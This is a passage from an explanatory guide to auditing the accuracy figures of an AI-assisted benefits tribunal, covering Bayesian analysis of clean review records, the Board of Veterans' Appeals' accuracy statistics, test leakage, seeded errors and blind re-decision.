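For the tribunal, the hidden failure is a review that detects no errors. Suppose the auditor initially gives this a 1% probability. She assumes that otherwise the review works and the system errs in 1% of cases, which would be a respectable rate for a tribunal.

If the review works, the chance of 500 clean results is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%. If it detects nothing, a clean result is certain. Bayes' rule weights each explanation by how plausible it was beforehand and by how well it predicts the result:

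chance that the review detects nothing = (0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0066) = 61%

So the clean record has raised her suspicion from 1% to 61%. Her suspicion would have been 3% after 100 clean reviews and over 99% after 1,000.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that the system makes almost no mistakes, which is the explanation the tribunal would prefer. Suppose the auditor gives that explanation a starting probability of one half.

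| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of 500 clean reviews | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review detects nothing | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| Review works, system almost never errs | 50% | about 100% | 97% |
| Review works, system errs in 1% of cases | 49% | 0.66% | 1% |

After the same 500 reviews, her suspicion is now only 2%. It would be 15% if she had started with a 5% probability, instead of 50%, that the system was near-perfect. Her suspicion should therefore depend on how plausible near-perfection was before the reviews.

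More clean reviews rule out the ordinary system, but they can't distinguish the near-perfect system from the useless review. Both would lead to the same results, so the odds between them stay at 50 to 1 however many decisions the staff check. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a test that would produce different results in each case, such as giving the reviewers files that contain known mistakes.

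A review that detects nothing is also an extreme case. Suppose she adds a 10% chance that the reviewers catch only one error in five, and leaves out the near-perfect system. After 500 clean results, there is a 70% chance that the review is this weak one and a 19% chance that it detects nothing. She should therefore look for reviewers who miss most errors, not just for ones who never open the file.

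### Gelman's objection

The statistician Andrew Gelman didn't believe a news report on the line-up example, Phys.org's *Why too much evidence can be a bad thing* (2016). In a blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, he wrote that he suspected the conclusion depended heavily on an assumption of independence, and that he saw no data on police line-ups in the paper. He found the mathematics interesting and somewhat relevant to real problems, but was disturbed by how readily people applied it to particular situations.

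His complaint about data is mostly right. The witnesses' error rates come from an experiment, but Gunn and colleagues chose the 1% and the 90% themselves, and those two numbers cause the fall in the table. Their statement that rates below 1% are probably too optimistic is an opinion about line-ups, not a measurement.

He is also right to worry about independence. The model lets a biased line-up affect every witness at once, but it treats witnesses' mistakes at a fair line-up as independent. A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that everyone might pick the same man because he has one striking feature, even in a properly run line-up. Agreement among ten witnesses would then be less unusual than the model implies, and so weaker evidence of both bias and guilt.

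A tribunal can avoid part of this problem because it can choose its sample. If a random-number generator picks the 500 cases, the 0.66% holds even if all the year's errors happened in one bad week. If staff take all 500 from the same fortnight, they could easily miss that week, and neither the rule of three nor the 61% applies.

The choice of starting probabilities is harder to defend. If the initial probability that the review is worthless is 0.1% instead of 1%, the 61% becomes 13%, and if it is 10%, the 61% becomes 94%. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, sees serious problems in putting numbers on such probabilities in legal cases, though he agrees that Bayesian thinking can stop people from overlooking the dependence between pieces of evidence. An auditor can publish the calculation with several starting probabilities, so that readers can see which ones they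 would have to accept to trust the record, but she shouldn't write "there is a 61% chance that the review is worthless."

The basic argument still holds without invented numbers. Derek Abbott, a co-author of the paper, told Phys.org about a woman whose DNA European police found at about 15 crime scenes between 1993 and 2008. The evidence was perfectly consistent, but she had committed none of the crimes. She worked in the factory that made the cotton swabs and had accidentally contaminated them.

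### What error rate should an auditor expect?

The result depends heavily on how often a working system makes errors. This table again assumes a 1% initial suspicion and leaves out the near-perfect system.

| Errors in a working system | Suspicion after 500 clean reviews |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 11% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 2% | over 99% |

Nobody has a good figure for automated tribunals, so the auditor has to start from what is known about human ones.

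Reversal rates are the easiest to find. In the year to September 2025, US federal courts of appeals reversed 7.9% of the cases they decided on the merits, according to a U.S. Courts table. The rate for cases from administrative agencies was 6.2%, ranging from 3.4% in one circuit to 33.9% in another. An unusual group of cases can also distort the national rate. The District of Columbia Circuit reversed 153 of 176 criminal cases, and without them the national rate for criminal appeals would be 5.4% instead of 7.5%. The table doesn't include the reasons for those reversals.

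A reversal rate could be higher or lower than the real error rate. Losing parties are more likely to appeal doubtful decisions, which raises the reversal rate. But many people with a wrong decision never appeal, and appeal courts usually accept the facts as the first decision-maker found them. The federal table also counts a partly reversed decision as affirmed. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* explains that appeals in American criminal cases are generally limited to procedural errors and rarely exonerate anyone.

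Disagreement between adjudicators can be seen even when nobody appeals. Chronicle Legal, a company that compiles official data on US Social Security hearings, reports that judges approved 57.6% of disability claims on average in the year to July 2026, and individual judges' rates ranged from 8.6% to 98.2%. Of 1,000 judges with at least 50 decisions, it counts 281 who approved less than half and 208 who approved more than 70%. Chance explains some of this variation for judges with few cases, but the judge who approved 98.2% had 273 cases.

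If two judges heard the same cases and one approved 40% while the other approved 70%, they would disagree on at least 30% of them. Assuming each case has one right answer, one judge would be wrong whenever they disagreed, so their average error rate would be at least 15%. Real judges hear different cases, and Chronicle Legal warns that case types, preparation and the quality of representation explain part of the spread. Some disability claims may also be so close that either answer is defensible. And agreement wouldn't prove that judges were right, since they could all make the same mistake.

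If careful reviewers would wrongly object to even 1% of correct decisions, they should raise about five objections in 500 decisions by a perfect system. A working review would then almost never produce zero objections, and the auditor's suspicion in the example with the near-perfect system would rise from 2% to 75%. She should therefore ask for every objection the reviewers raised, including those they later withdrew. A few withdrawn objections would be reassuring.

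Estimates of wrongful conviction vary far more. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty* reports a study in which researchers in Japan gave people rates of 4.1%, 1% or 0.027% to see how such figures affect support for capital punishment. The highest rate is about 150 times the lowest. The highest matches a 2014 estimate for people sentenced to death in the United States, whose cases get unusually close scrutiny. The lowest matches a figure that Justice Antonin Scalia quoted in 2006. That figure is a guess, because the prosecutor who calculated it multiplied the known exonerations by a guessed factor of about ten, meant to be generous, and divided by 15 million felony convictions.

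Exonerations are a poor count of errors because somebody has to find new evidence and persuade a court to accept it. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* examines 15 from the Netherlands, and a case review unit was involved in only four of them. Fifteen exonerations could come from a careful court system or from one that seldom reviews its convictions. Trials also use a different standard of proof from benefit appeals, so even a reliable error rate for trials wouldn't apply to those appeals. Gunn and colleagues use a 2007 estimate that juries convict 14% of innocent defendants and acquit 25% of guilty ones, but the 2007 study inferred these rates from how often judges and juries agreed, so they depend on assumptions about the errors judges and juries share.

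Checks of randomly chosen decisions would be a better guide, especially for the same kind of case. Asylum decisions are closer to an automated tribunal's work than convictions are, and 42% of a British sample had significant errors, although such errors may not change the outcome. None of these sources supports starting from the assumption that the error rate on disputed facts is below 0.1%. Software might still do better than people, but the tribunal should have to show that with evidence other than its own reviews that found no errors.

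A near-perfect record is much more plausible for some questions than for others. In Abbott's example, witnesses pick out an apple from a line-up of bananas, and it would be no surprise if they all agreed. The tribunal's equivalent is an appeal that turns only on whether a form arrived by the deadline. The auditor should therefore split the 500 reviews by type of dispute. If 450 of them were about deadlines, the clean record is believable but provides little evidence about the other cases. If most were about whether someone had a good reason to miss work, she should suspect that the review missed errors before she concludes that the system is that accurate.

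## How an accuracy figure comes to look perfect

An accuracy figure is the share of a set of decisions that somebody marked as correct. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a bad way of marking. An auditor should therefore ask what the markers compared each decision with, who they were, which cases they counted, and what information the software had when it made each decision.

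### What counts as an error

The reference standard is whatever the markers compare a decision with. For an appeal about a deadline, it can be the calendar. For an appeal about whether a worker had good cause to miss a shift, the tribunal has to use somebody's judgment, such as a second referee's opinion, a higher court's ruling, or the decision a referee made in the same case years ago. Any of these can be wrong, and the same software could get a different score depending on which one is used.

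Agencies don't agree on what to look for either. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) reports that the US Social Security Administration wants decisions that are factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and in line with policy. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals has defined an accurate decision as one that is "deficiency free".

The Board hears appeals from veterans who disagree with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) about their benefits. People, not software, wrote the decisions discussed here, but the Board's is the best-documented example of an accuracy figure that looked too good.

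Changing the standard can raise an accuracy figure without improving any decisions. In 2001, the Board reported that 87% of its decisions were accurate. Its reviewers failed a decision for a mistake in any of six areas, including format, which covered grammar and spelling. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, thought this made the Board look worse than it was, since a court wouldn't normally overturn a decision over its format. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) reports that the figure rose to 92% when the Board left out format errors. By 2005, the Board was routinely excluding some kinds of error, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005).

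GAO's advice was sensible, because a spelling mistake doesn't affect whether a veteran gets a pension. But anyone who compared the old figure with the new one would have seen a five-point improvement, even though the decisions had not become more accurate. In 1999 and 2000, the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which hears appeals from the Board, had reversed or sent back, in whole or in part, about 67% of the Board decisions it ruled on.

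### The Board of Veterans' Appeals study

For nearly 15 years, the Board picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft opinions at random for an extra check by full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The Board wanted the programme to measure its accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the court overturned.

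The random selection allowed Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, to test whether the check worked. They had internal data on nearly 600,000 cases, and one of them, David Ames, had run the review office. Because the attorneys read a random sample of drafts, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should otherwise have been alike. If the review removed errors, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions and the court overturned fewer.

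The review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and the estimates were precise, so a shortage of cases doesn't explain the result.

The review did not improve decisions in a way that affected appeals, but that doesn't by itself show that the accuracy figure was wrong. For over a decade, the Board reported accuracy of 91% to 95%. If only about 6% of drafts contained errors, correcting every one might have prevented few appeals.

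The better evidence against the figure comes from appeals to the court. When veterans appealed a decision that the reviewers had called error-free, the court still reversed it or sent it back about three-quarters of the time, two of the researchers wrote in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The reviewers found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions.

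The three-quarters rate can't be applied to all the Board's decisions, because veterans and their lawyers tend to appeal the weaker ones. But it can be used to estimate a rough range for the Board's accuracy by the court's standard. Suppose the reviewers pass 94 drafts out of 100, and veterans appeal a tenth of those, which is close to GAO's estimate for all Board decisions in 1999 and 2000. The court then sends back three-quarters of the appealed decisions, or about seven. If every unappealed decision was sound, that leaves 87 good decisions out of 100. If the unappealed decisions were as bad as the appealed ones, it leaves about 24. The inputs come from different years, so neither number is exact, but 94% is well above the range.

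Ho and his co-authors concluded that the programme probably failed by design. The office that looked for errors also produced the accuracy figure that the Board gave to Congress, so each error it found made the Board look worse. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* quotes Ames saying that some of the Board's most talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number". The VA's general counsel questioned the figure in 2010 because the court was sending so many decisions back.

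The accuracy figure also hardly changed when the workload grew. In 2018, the Board decided 85,288 cases, 62% more than the year before, and reported 94% accuracy. More staff might explain this, but an auditor should ask how the Board kept the figure steady.

### GAO's findings and the Board's reply

GAO looked at the Board again in 2023. Curda (2023) told a House subcommittee in *VA Disability Benefits* that reviewers counted only mistakes that the Board called "undebatable". A reviewer who found one had to take it to a meeting, and it counted only if most of the review attorneys and their chief agreed.

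In the 2022 fiscal year, the reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer of the Board's two appeal systems:

1 − (144 ÷ 1,779) = 91.9%

The Board had a target of 92% and put the margin of error on its yearly figures at about 1.5 percentage points, which is reasonable for a sample of that size. But that margin doesn't cover errors the reviewers missed.

GAO also found that one official calculated the figure and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined, and when it reconstructed the data from old memos and emails, the results didn't match the figures it had reported. Judges were free to ignore reviewers' memos about errors, and the Board didn't track whether they made the corrections, so it couldn't say how many known errors reached veterans.

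From 2020 to 2022, 14% of the recorded errors in the newer system were failures to address an issue, and another 12% were failures to address one of the veteran's arguments. A coverage table is meant to reveal these omissions.

Over the same period, the court wholly or partly sent back more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed. The Board replied that this rate is a poor measure of the quality of its decisions. Most of these cases go back because the veteran's lawyer and the VA's lawyers agree to it, often without a judge looking at the case. The usual reason is that the Board didn't explain its decision adequately, a judgment the Board considers subjective. The court reverses outright only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals.

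The Board has a point, because a decision with poor reasons can still have the right outcome. It would therefore be inaccurate to say that the Board gets 80% of appealed cases wrong. But court officials told GAO that when the two sides agree to send a case back, the VA is generally acknowledging that there was a factual or legal error or that the case needs more information. Inadequate reasons are also one of the main things to look for when auditing whether a tribunal considered the evidence. The Board's figure and the court's figure measure different things, and neither measures how many veterans got the benefits they were entitled to.

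The Board accepted most of GAO's recommendations, at least in principle, but refused to study whether its judges decide similar cases alike, because it thought such a study would threaten their independence. GAO replied that studying consistency doesn't force judges to be consistent.

According to an update on the page for GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board adopted written procedures in December 2024. A second official now certifies the calculation, and judges must state whether they will correct each error. The Board has also renamed its "accuracy rate" the "quality assurance rate", a less misleading name. The update mentions no change in what counts as an error. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* reports that the court still sends back about 80% of the decisions it reviews.

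### Errors that nobody appeals

In its reply to GAO, the Board also pointed out that over 92% of its decisions go unappealed. A tribunal can easily get a high accuracy figure by counting every unappealed decision as correct. If veterans appeal 8% of decisions and the court sends back 80% of those, it sends back 6.4% of all decisions. Counting the rest as correct would make the Board about 94% accurate. That is almost exactly the figure it reported for 2018, though the match is a coincidence.

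Selective correction means that a tribunal learns of an error only when somebody challenges the decision, and counts all other decisions as right. Suppose a tribunal makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions, wrongly denying benefits to 700 people and wrongly granting them to 300. Only 70 of the 700 go to court, along with 130 people who were rightly denied benefits. Nobody challenges the wrong grants. The court accepts most of the tribunal's findings of fact, so it overturns only 40 of the 70 wrong denials it reviews.

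| How the tribunal counts | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overturned, out of all decisions | 40 of 10,000 | 99.6% |
| Decisions overturned, out of those appealed | 40 of 200 | 80% |
| All wrong decisions, out of all decisions | 1,000 of 10,000 | 90% |

The tribunal can calculate the first two figures from its own records, but for the third it has to check decisions that nobody appealed. It can improve the first figure by making appeals harder. If a shorter deadline halves the number of people who go to court, the court overturns 20 decisions instead of 40, and the tribunal can report 99.8%.

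Ho, Marcus and Ray point out that the law often allows appeals only by people who were denied benefits, so courts rarely see a wrongful grant. Detention can also affect whether an immigrant appeals, however bad the ruling. They cite the veterans study, which found that errors were about as common in unappealed decisions as in all decisions.

If a vendor trains its software on the tribunal's past decisions and treats the 660 uncorrected denials as correct, the software will learn to make the same mistakes, and tests against those decisions will score the mistakes as accurate.

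### When accuracy means that staff accepted the draft

A tribunal may also count a draft as accurate if the referee signs it unchanged. The figure then depends on the referees as much as on the software. Suppose the software drafts 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 wrong. The table compares careful referees with those who mostly defer to the draft.

| | Careful referees | Deferring referees |
|---|---|---|
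| Wrong drafts that they correct | 80% | 10% |
| Correct drafts that they wrongly change | 2% | 0% |
| Drafts accepted, which the tribunal reports as accuracy | 90.2% | 99% |
| Wrong decisions issued | 380 | 900 |

The tribunal with the deferring referees issues more than twice as many wrong decisions as the careful tribunal but reports much better accuracy. Its figure would also barely change if the software got worse. If the number of wrong drafts doubled to 2,000, its reported accuracy would fall only from 99% to 98%, while the number of wrong decisions it issued would double to 1,800. The careful tribunal's reported accuracy would drop to about 82%, which would probably prompt an investigation.

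The best evidence on whether officials defer to software comes from criminal courts, where judges see computer-generated scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or fail to appear. Judges often depart from these scores, according to a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*.

In the only randomised field trial found, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the software's recommendation 70% of the time. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often their decisions turned out to be wrong. In one laboratory study, people who saw a program's prediction changed their own in only 7% of cases. A study of sentencing in Virginia found that the software's influence on judges shrank over time.

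The review concludes that the evidence so far doesn't point to over-reliance. This should make an auditor slower to assume that a referee approves drafts without checking them, but a risk score is very different from a drafted decision. A judge who disagrees with a score can simply make a different order, whereas a referee who disagrees with a draft has to find the mistake in several pages of fluent text and rewrite the reasons, perhaps with dozens of appeals waiting. The review also cites a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost entirely. So judges can defer heavily to advice, at least from a person they work with.

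Workload probably matters too. The veterans researchers describe judges who had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, each typically with thousands of pages of exhibits. One judge told them, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed," and said he was signing decisions he would never have signed in earlier years.

A count of altered drafts can show that referees almost never intervene, but not whether they should have. In the bail research, some judges did better than the software when they overruled it. Others did worse, partly because they jailed defendants with out-of-state addresses, even though such an address is a weak predictor of misbehavior.

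To measure deference directly, the auditor can pick some appeals at random and have the referee record her own outcome before she sees the draft. If referees reach the same outcome as the hidden draft in 85% of these appeals but accept 99% of the drafts they see, seeing the draft changes their minds in about 14% of cases. Some of those changes may be improvements, because a draft can remind a referee of something she overlooked, so someone other than the referee should examine those cases. Either way, the tribunal shouldn't report the 99% as accuracy.

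### Tests that give away the answer

Before using its software, a tribunal usually tests it on old cases. This is convenient because the files are complete and each case already has a decision to compare with the software's output. But the software may get information about that decision that it wouldn't have in a live case. This is called leakage, and it can make a poor system look excellent.

Research on predicting court decisions has a serious problem of this kind. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% predicted court decisions, as they had all set out to do. They call the other experiments flawed, unreliable and of limited use in legal work.

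In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that researchers often make the mistake of giving the model the text of the judgment with the verdict still in it. A reader objected that this misstates the survey. The dispute matters little to an auditor, because cutting out the verdict doesn't solve the problem.

A judge or referee normally writes the statement of facts after deciding who should win, and chooses facts that explain the result. The warehouse worker's file contains the phone bill that supports her account, but the decision against her may say only that she "claims to have telephoned". A program that reads this sentence can guess that she lost without weighing any evidence. If it is given the bill and the supervisor's testimony instead, it has to weigh them, as the tribunal wants it to.

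Old decisions can also be in the model's training data, and the model may have memorized who won. Unemployment decisions get less publicity than court judgments, so a general-purpose model is less likely to have been trained on them, but a vendor may have trained the tribunal's version on the agency's own archive. If the test cases come from the same archive, the test partly measures how well the model memorized past outcomes.

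If the software searches a database of past appeals, as in Nevada's plans, an auditor should ask whether the agency removed the test cases from that database before the test. If it didn't, the search could have given the model the referee's ruling in the case it was supposed to decide.

The auditor can guard against leaked decisions by testing the software on cases decided after the training cut-off, the date when the model's training data ends. The auditor also needs this date for every later round of training and for the search database. Better still, the tribunal can run the software on pending appeals, lock the drafts away, and compare them with the referees' decisions later, since a decision can't leak before it is made.

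The facts should come from the original filings as they stood just before the decision. The auditor can reconstruct them from the receipts and times in the evidence inventory. She shouldn't use the bundle prepared for a later court appeal, because it will usually contain the decision.

If the tribunal has to use later documents, it should mask words that reveal the outcome, such as "dismissed" and "failed to establish". This is the weakest of these protections, because the choice of facts still hints at the result. Details outside the text can also reveal the outcome, such as the file name "denial_letter_final" or a payment record dated a week after the decision.

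The auditor can test for leakage by giving the software only the case number and the parties' names and asking who won. If its answers are much more accurate than always naming the side that usually wins, the software probably has access to the results.

She can also compare the software's accuracy on cases from before and after the cut-off. Suppose it agrees with the referees in 94% of 400 earlier appeals and 86% of 400 later ones. The gap is eight points, with a 95% confidence interval of about four to twelve, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Leakage is the most obvious explanation, although a new law or a different mix of cases could also explain some of the gap.

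Even a test without leakage treats the old decisions as correct, including those that were wrong. If a referee missed the phone bill and wrongly denied an appeal in 2022, the test scores the software as right if it also denies the appeal and wrong if it reads the bill and grants the appeal.

### Easy cases

The mix of cases can also produce a high figure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of the people arrested go on to reoffend, a program that always predicts "won't reoffend" is right more than 95% of the time. Likewise, if only 8% of appeals to a tribunal deserve to succeed, software that denied all of them would be 92% accurate and would pass Nevada's 90% requirement. The auditor should ask for separate figures for the appeals that should have succeeded, where this software would score 0%, and the appeals that should have failed, where it would score 100%.

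Sometimes a nearly perfect figure is correct. Suppose a tribunal uses its software only for appeals about whether a form arrived within 21 days. The software compares two dates and makes four mistakes in 4,000 decisions, an accuracy of 99.9%. This figure is easy to verify because the auditor can recalculate the dates from the filing receipts without asking for anyone's opinion.

The auditor needs to check how the tribunal chose the cases it counts. The tribunal has to sort appeals before the software drafts any decisions. If staff move an appeal to the "complex" pile whenever a referee rejects the draft, the software's failures disappear from the count. Suppose referees had rejected another 300 drafts, all of them wrong, and staff had moved those appeals to the complex pile. The tribunal would report four errors in 3,700 decisions, or 99.9% accuracy, but the accuracy for all 4,000 drafts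 would be 92.4%.

She should also read some of the cases, because an appeal about a deadline isn't always easy. If a worker filed three days late because she was in hospital, the dates show that she missed the deadline, but somebody still has to decide whether she had a good reason.

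## Finding the errors that the record does not show

The hypothetical tribunal's 500 reviews found no errors. The system could be accurate, or the reviewers could be missing its errors, so the auditor starts by testing the reviewers. If they miss many errors, she needs other people to decide a sample of the cases again.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that the auditor deliberately puts in a file to measure whether reviewers catch it. Suppose she places 40 flawed drafts among the real ones in the review queue, and the reviewers catch 14. Their review sensitivity, the share of errors that a review detects, is 14 ÷ 40 = 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 50%.

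The upper bound of 0.6% on the tribunal's error rate assumed that reviewers miss nothing. With a sensitivity of 35%, it becomes:

0.6% ÷ 0.35 = 1.7%

That is about 170 wrong decisions a year instead of 60. If the true sensitivity is 22%, the figure is about 270. The auditor should count a seed as caught only when the reviewer identifies the planted mistake, because a reviewer can send a draft back for its grammar without noticing the missing exhibit.

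The 35% applies to real errors only if the seeds resemble them. Suppose 20 of the seeds contain a wrong fact and 20 leave out a document that should have changed the result. The reviewers catch 12 of the wrong facts but only 2 of the omissions. If three-quarters of the tribunal's real errors are omissions, the sensitivity that matters is:

(0.25 × 60%) + (0.75 × 10%) = 22.5%

Nobody knows the real mix beforehand, so the auditor should publish a separate sensitivity for each type of error.

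The tribunal's own software can write the most realistic seeded errors. To seed an omission, the auditor takes a closed case, deletes a phone bill from the prompt, and lets the system draft a decision. She puts that draft in the queue with the complete file. It will read like the other drafts because the same system wrote it. She still has to check that the decision is wrong, since the claimant might have lost even with the bill.

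#### Keeping seeds away from real people

A planted flawed draft must never go into a live case, because a real person could lose her benefit if the reviewer missed the flaw. The auditor should use closed cases with changed names, or invented claimants, and give the tribunal's mailing software a list of case numbers for which it must never send a decision. She should test that block with a harmless dummy case first. Afterwards, she should remove the planted drafts from the tribunal's statistics, its database of past appeals and any data that a vendor might use for training.

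Reviewers should know that the tribunal runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. Someone also has to play the claimant, in case a reviewer asks for another document.

### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

The nearest precedent is a programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory's quality staff began slipping mock cases into the normal workload in September 2015. By the end of 2018 they had submitted 973. Analysts had completed 901 of these, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests.

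Analysts spotted the tests from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, several blood kits had consecutive case numbers, and one examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's collection. Analysts get a Starbucks gift card for spotting a test and pay $1 for a wrong guess. The rewards help the quality staff improve their mock cases, but they also made analysts more watchful, so a tribunal that copied the idea might measure its reviewers when they are more alert than usual.

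The laboratory took precautions to keep mock evidence out of real investigations. It limited mock fingerprint cases to offences for which examiners search only the local database. For DNA, an internal database of staff and purchased samples stops mock profiles from entering the national one. Police officers let the laboratory submit requests in their names, and the laboratory told them about each one so that they wouldn't deny knowing about the case if an analyst called.

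Houston's record is perfect, so it should be questioned in the same way as the tribunal's. Two mock cases exposed mistakes. In one, an analyst captured only parts of the text messages on a phone. In the other, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work. The laboratory tightened its procedures, but its record of satisfactory results stayed at 100%.

The firearms results depend even more on the scoring. In *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), examiners completed 51 mock cases without an unsatisfactory result, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer, or 43%. (The paper gives 40.3%, apparently because it divides by all 558 comparisons, including items unfit for comparison.) The laboratory had deliberately made some of the evidence difficult, so caution may often have been right.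 But an error-free record here means only that no examiner gave a definite wrong answer. If a tribunal's reviewers can mark a flawed draft as "defensible", the auditor should count those marks separately.

Easy tests also understate error rates. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that error rates on the main commercial firearms test are generally 1% or less, and that the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. In one 2023 test, examiners wrongly matched bullets from different guns in 19% of the harder comparisons, while 98% of examiners answered an easy comparison correctly. Similarly, a weak review could score highly if the auditor seeded only invented exhibits with absurd names.

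A good set of seeds therefore includes obvious mistakes, close calls and some sound drafts. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* shows this range in the laboratory's tests, which included 89 samples without alcohol and 228 at five concentrations from 0.08 to 0.25.

Houston aims for mock cases to equal about 5% of its monthly output. At that rate, 40 seeds would need a queue of about 800 cases, more than the tribunal reviews in a year. The auditor can use a higher rate, but reviewers who have never found an error may become suspicious when flawed drafts start arriving every day.

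Houston's mock cases test the whole laboratory, but the 40 flawed drafts test only the reviewers. A tribunal could follow Houston more closely by filing complete mock appeals with known right answers, which would also test the intake, text recognition and drafting software.

### Choosing cases to review again

Even an excellent score on the seeds doesn't show how many real errors there are. To estimate that, the auditor needs a new sample of decisions, reviewed by people who haven't already approved them.

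The auditor should draw most of her sample at random from all the year's cases, so that she can estimate the overall error rate. She then adds cases where errors are likely: those with long files, poor scans, interpreted hearings or people without a representative.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 cases fall into at least one of these groups. The auditor draws 300 cases from the whole year, which gives her 60 difficult cases and 240 others, then adds another 200 difficult cases chosen at random.

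| | Difficult cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the year | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Cases reviewed | 260 | 240 |
| Cases that each reviewed case represents | 7.7 | 33.3 |
| Errors found | 13 | 3 |
| Estimated errors in the year | 100 | 100 |

As with the hearing recordings, the auditor weights each group by its share of the total, which gives 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 2%. The true rate could be from about 1% to 4%, mainly because half of the estimate comes from three errors. Adding difficult cases is a good way to find errors, but if they replace too much of the random core, the overall estimate gets worse.

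The auditor should also investigate cases that come from complaints or tips, but leave them out of the estimate.

The tribunal also has to protect the reviewers' time. The US Social Security Administration had five quality reviews of its judges' decisions, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that it cut back two of them in 2016 after moving staff to help speed up claims.

### Blind re-decision

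In a blind re-decision, fresh adjudicators decide the sampled cases from the original file without seeing the software's draft or the tribunal's decision. This can reveal errors that reviewers miss because a fluent draft has persuaded them. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. The true answers were unknown, so the blind examiners may not have been more accurate, but the result is a good reason to doubt agreement from reviewers who have read the draft.

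The auditor rebuilds each file from the evidence inventory, using the hearing recording instead of the software's transcript or summary. Each adjudicator records the outcome, a finding on every disputed issue, and the evidence that decided it. They should work on these cases as carefully as on live ones. According to a University of Cambridge article, the sentencing researcher Uhl worries that judges pay little attention to hypothetical cases, and that researchers then mistake inattention for real disagreement.

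Even careful people will disagree about some cases. Copus and Hübert (2025), in *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes*, estimate that at least 38% of cases in the US Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, could come out differently if different judges heard them. Routine benefit appeals are probably less contentious, but one adjudicator's answer still isn't a safe reference standard.

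The auditor also cannot correct for a strict adjudicator by adjusting all her decisions. Research described by BI Norwegian Business School (2026) used panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States, where several judges decide the same case, and found that a judge who is stricter in general isn't stricter in every case. A better method is to have several people decide each case separately, for example three adjudicators who each decide the same 200 cases.

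| Result | Cases | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree with the tribunal | 150 | No error found |
| All three disagree with the tribunal | 8 | Probable error |
| They split two to one | 42 | Contested |

The auditor should report the probable error rate of 4% and the contested rate of 21% separately. A contested outcome isn't an error merely because two people out of three would have decided differently. The decision can still contain an error, such as a false statement that the claimant sent no documents, so the auditor checks the facts and reasons in those cases too.

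She should also compare how often the tribunal disagrees with the adjudicators and how often they disagree with each other. On average, two adjudicators disagree in 14% of these cases. If the tribunal sided with the majority in 28 of the 42 contested cases, it disagreed with the average adjudicator in 13%, no more often than the adjudicators disagree with each other. Some of the eight probable errors may therefore also be close calls. The adjudicators' notes should help to settle this. If all three relied on a hospital note that the tribunal's decision never mentions, the case for an error is strong.

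Agreement rates, like accuracy figures, should be reported separately for grants and denials, as they are in the Social Security Administration's *Annual Data for Disability Case Review of Administrative Law Judge Hearing Decisions*.

Blind re-decision takes a lot of work. Nevada officials said that writing a ruling by hand takes three hours on average. At that rate, three adjudicators who each decide the same 200 cases would need 1,800 hours in total, or about a year of one person's work. The method also can't detect an error that all the adjudicators would make, or one caused by evidence that nobody obtained.

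### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Fresh reviewers miss errors too, but the overlap between the errors they find gives some idea of how many. Suppose two people separately check the same sample of decisions. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 4 errors on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different errors.

The second reviewer caught 4 of the first reviewer's 12 errors, or a third. If she catches a third of all errors, her 10 must be a third of the total:

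12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

So there are an estimated 30 errors, 12 of them unseen. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations by catching and marking animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* applies the formula to software defects. With only 4 shared errors, the estimate is very uncertain, and one common method gives a 95% interval of about 21 to 51.

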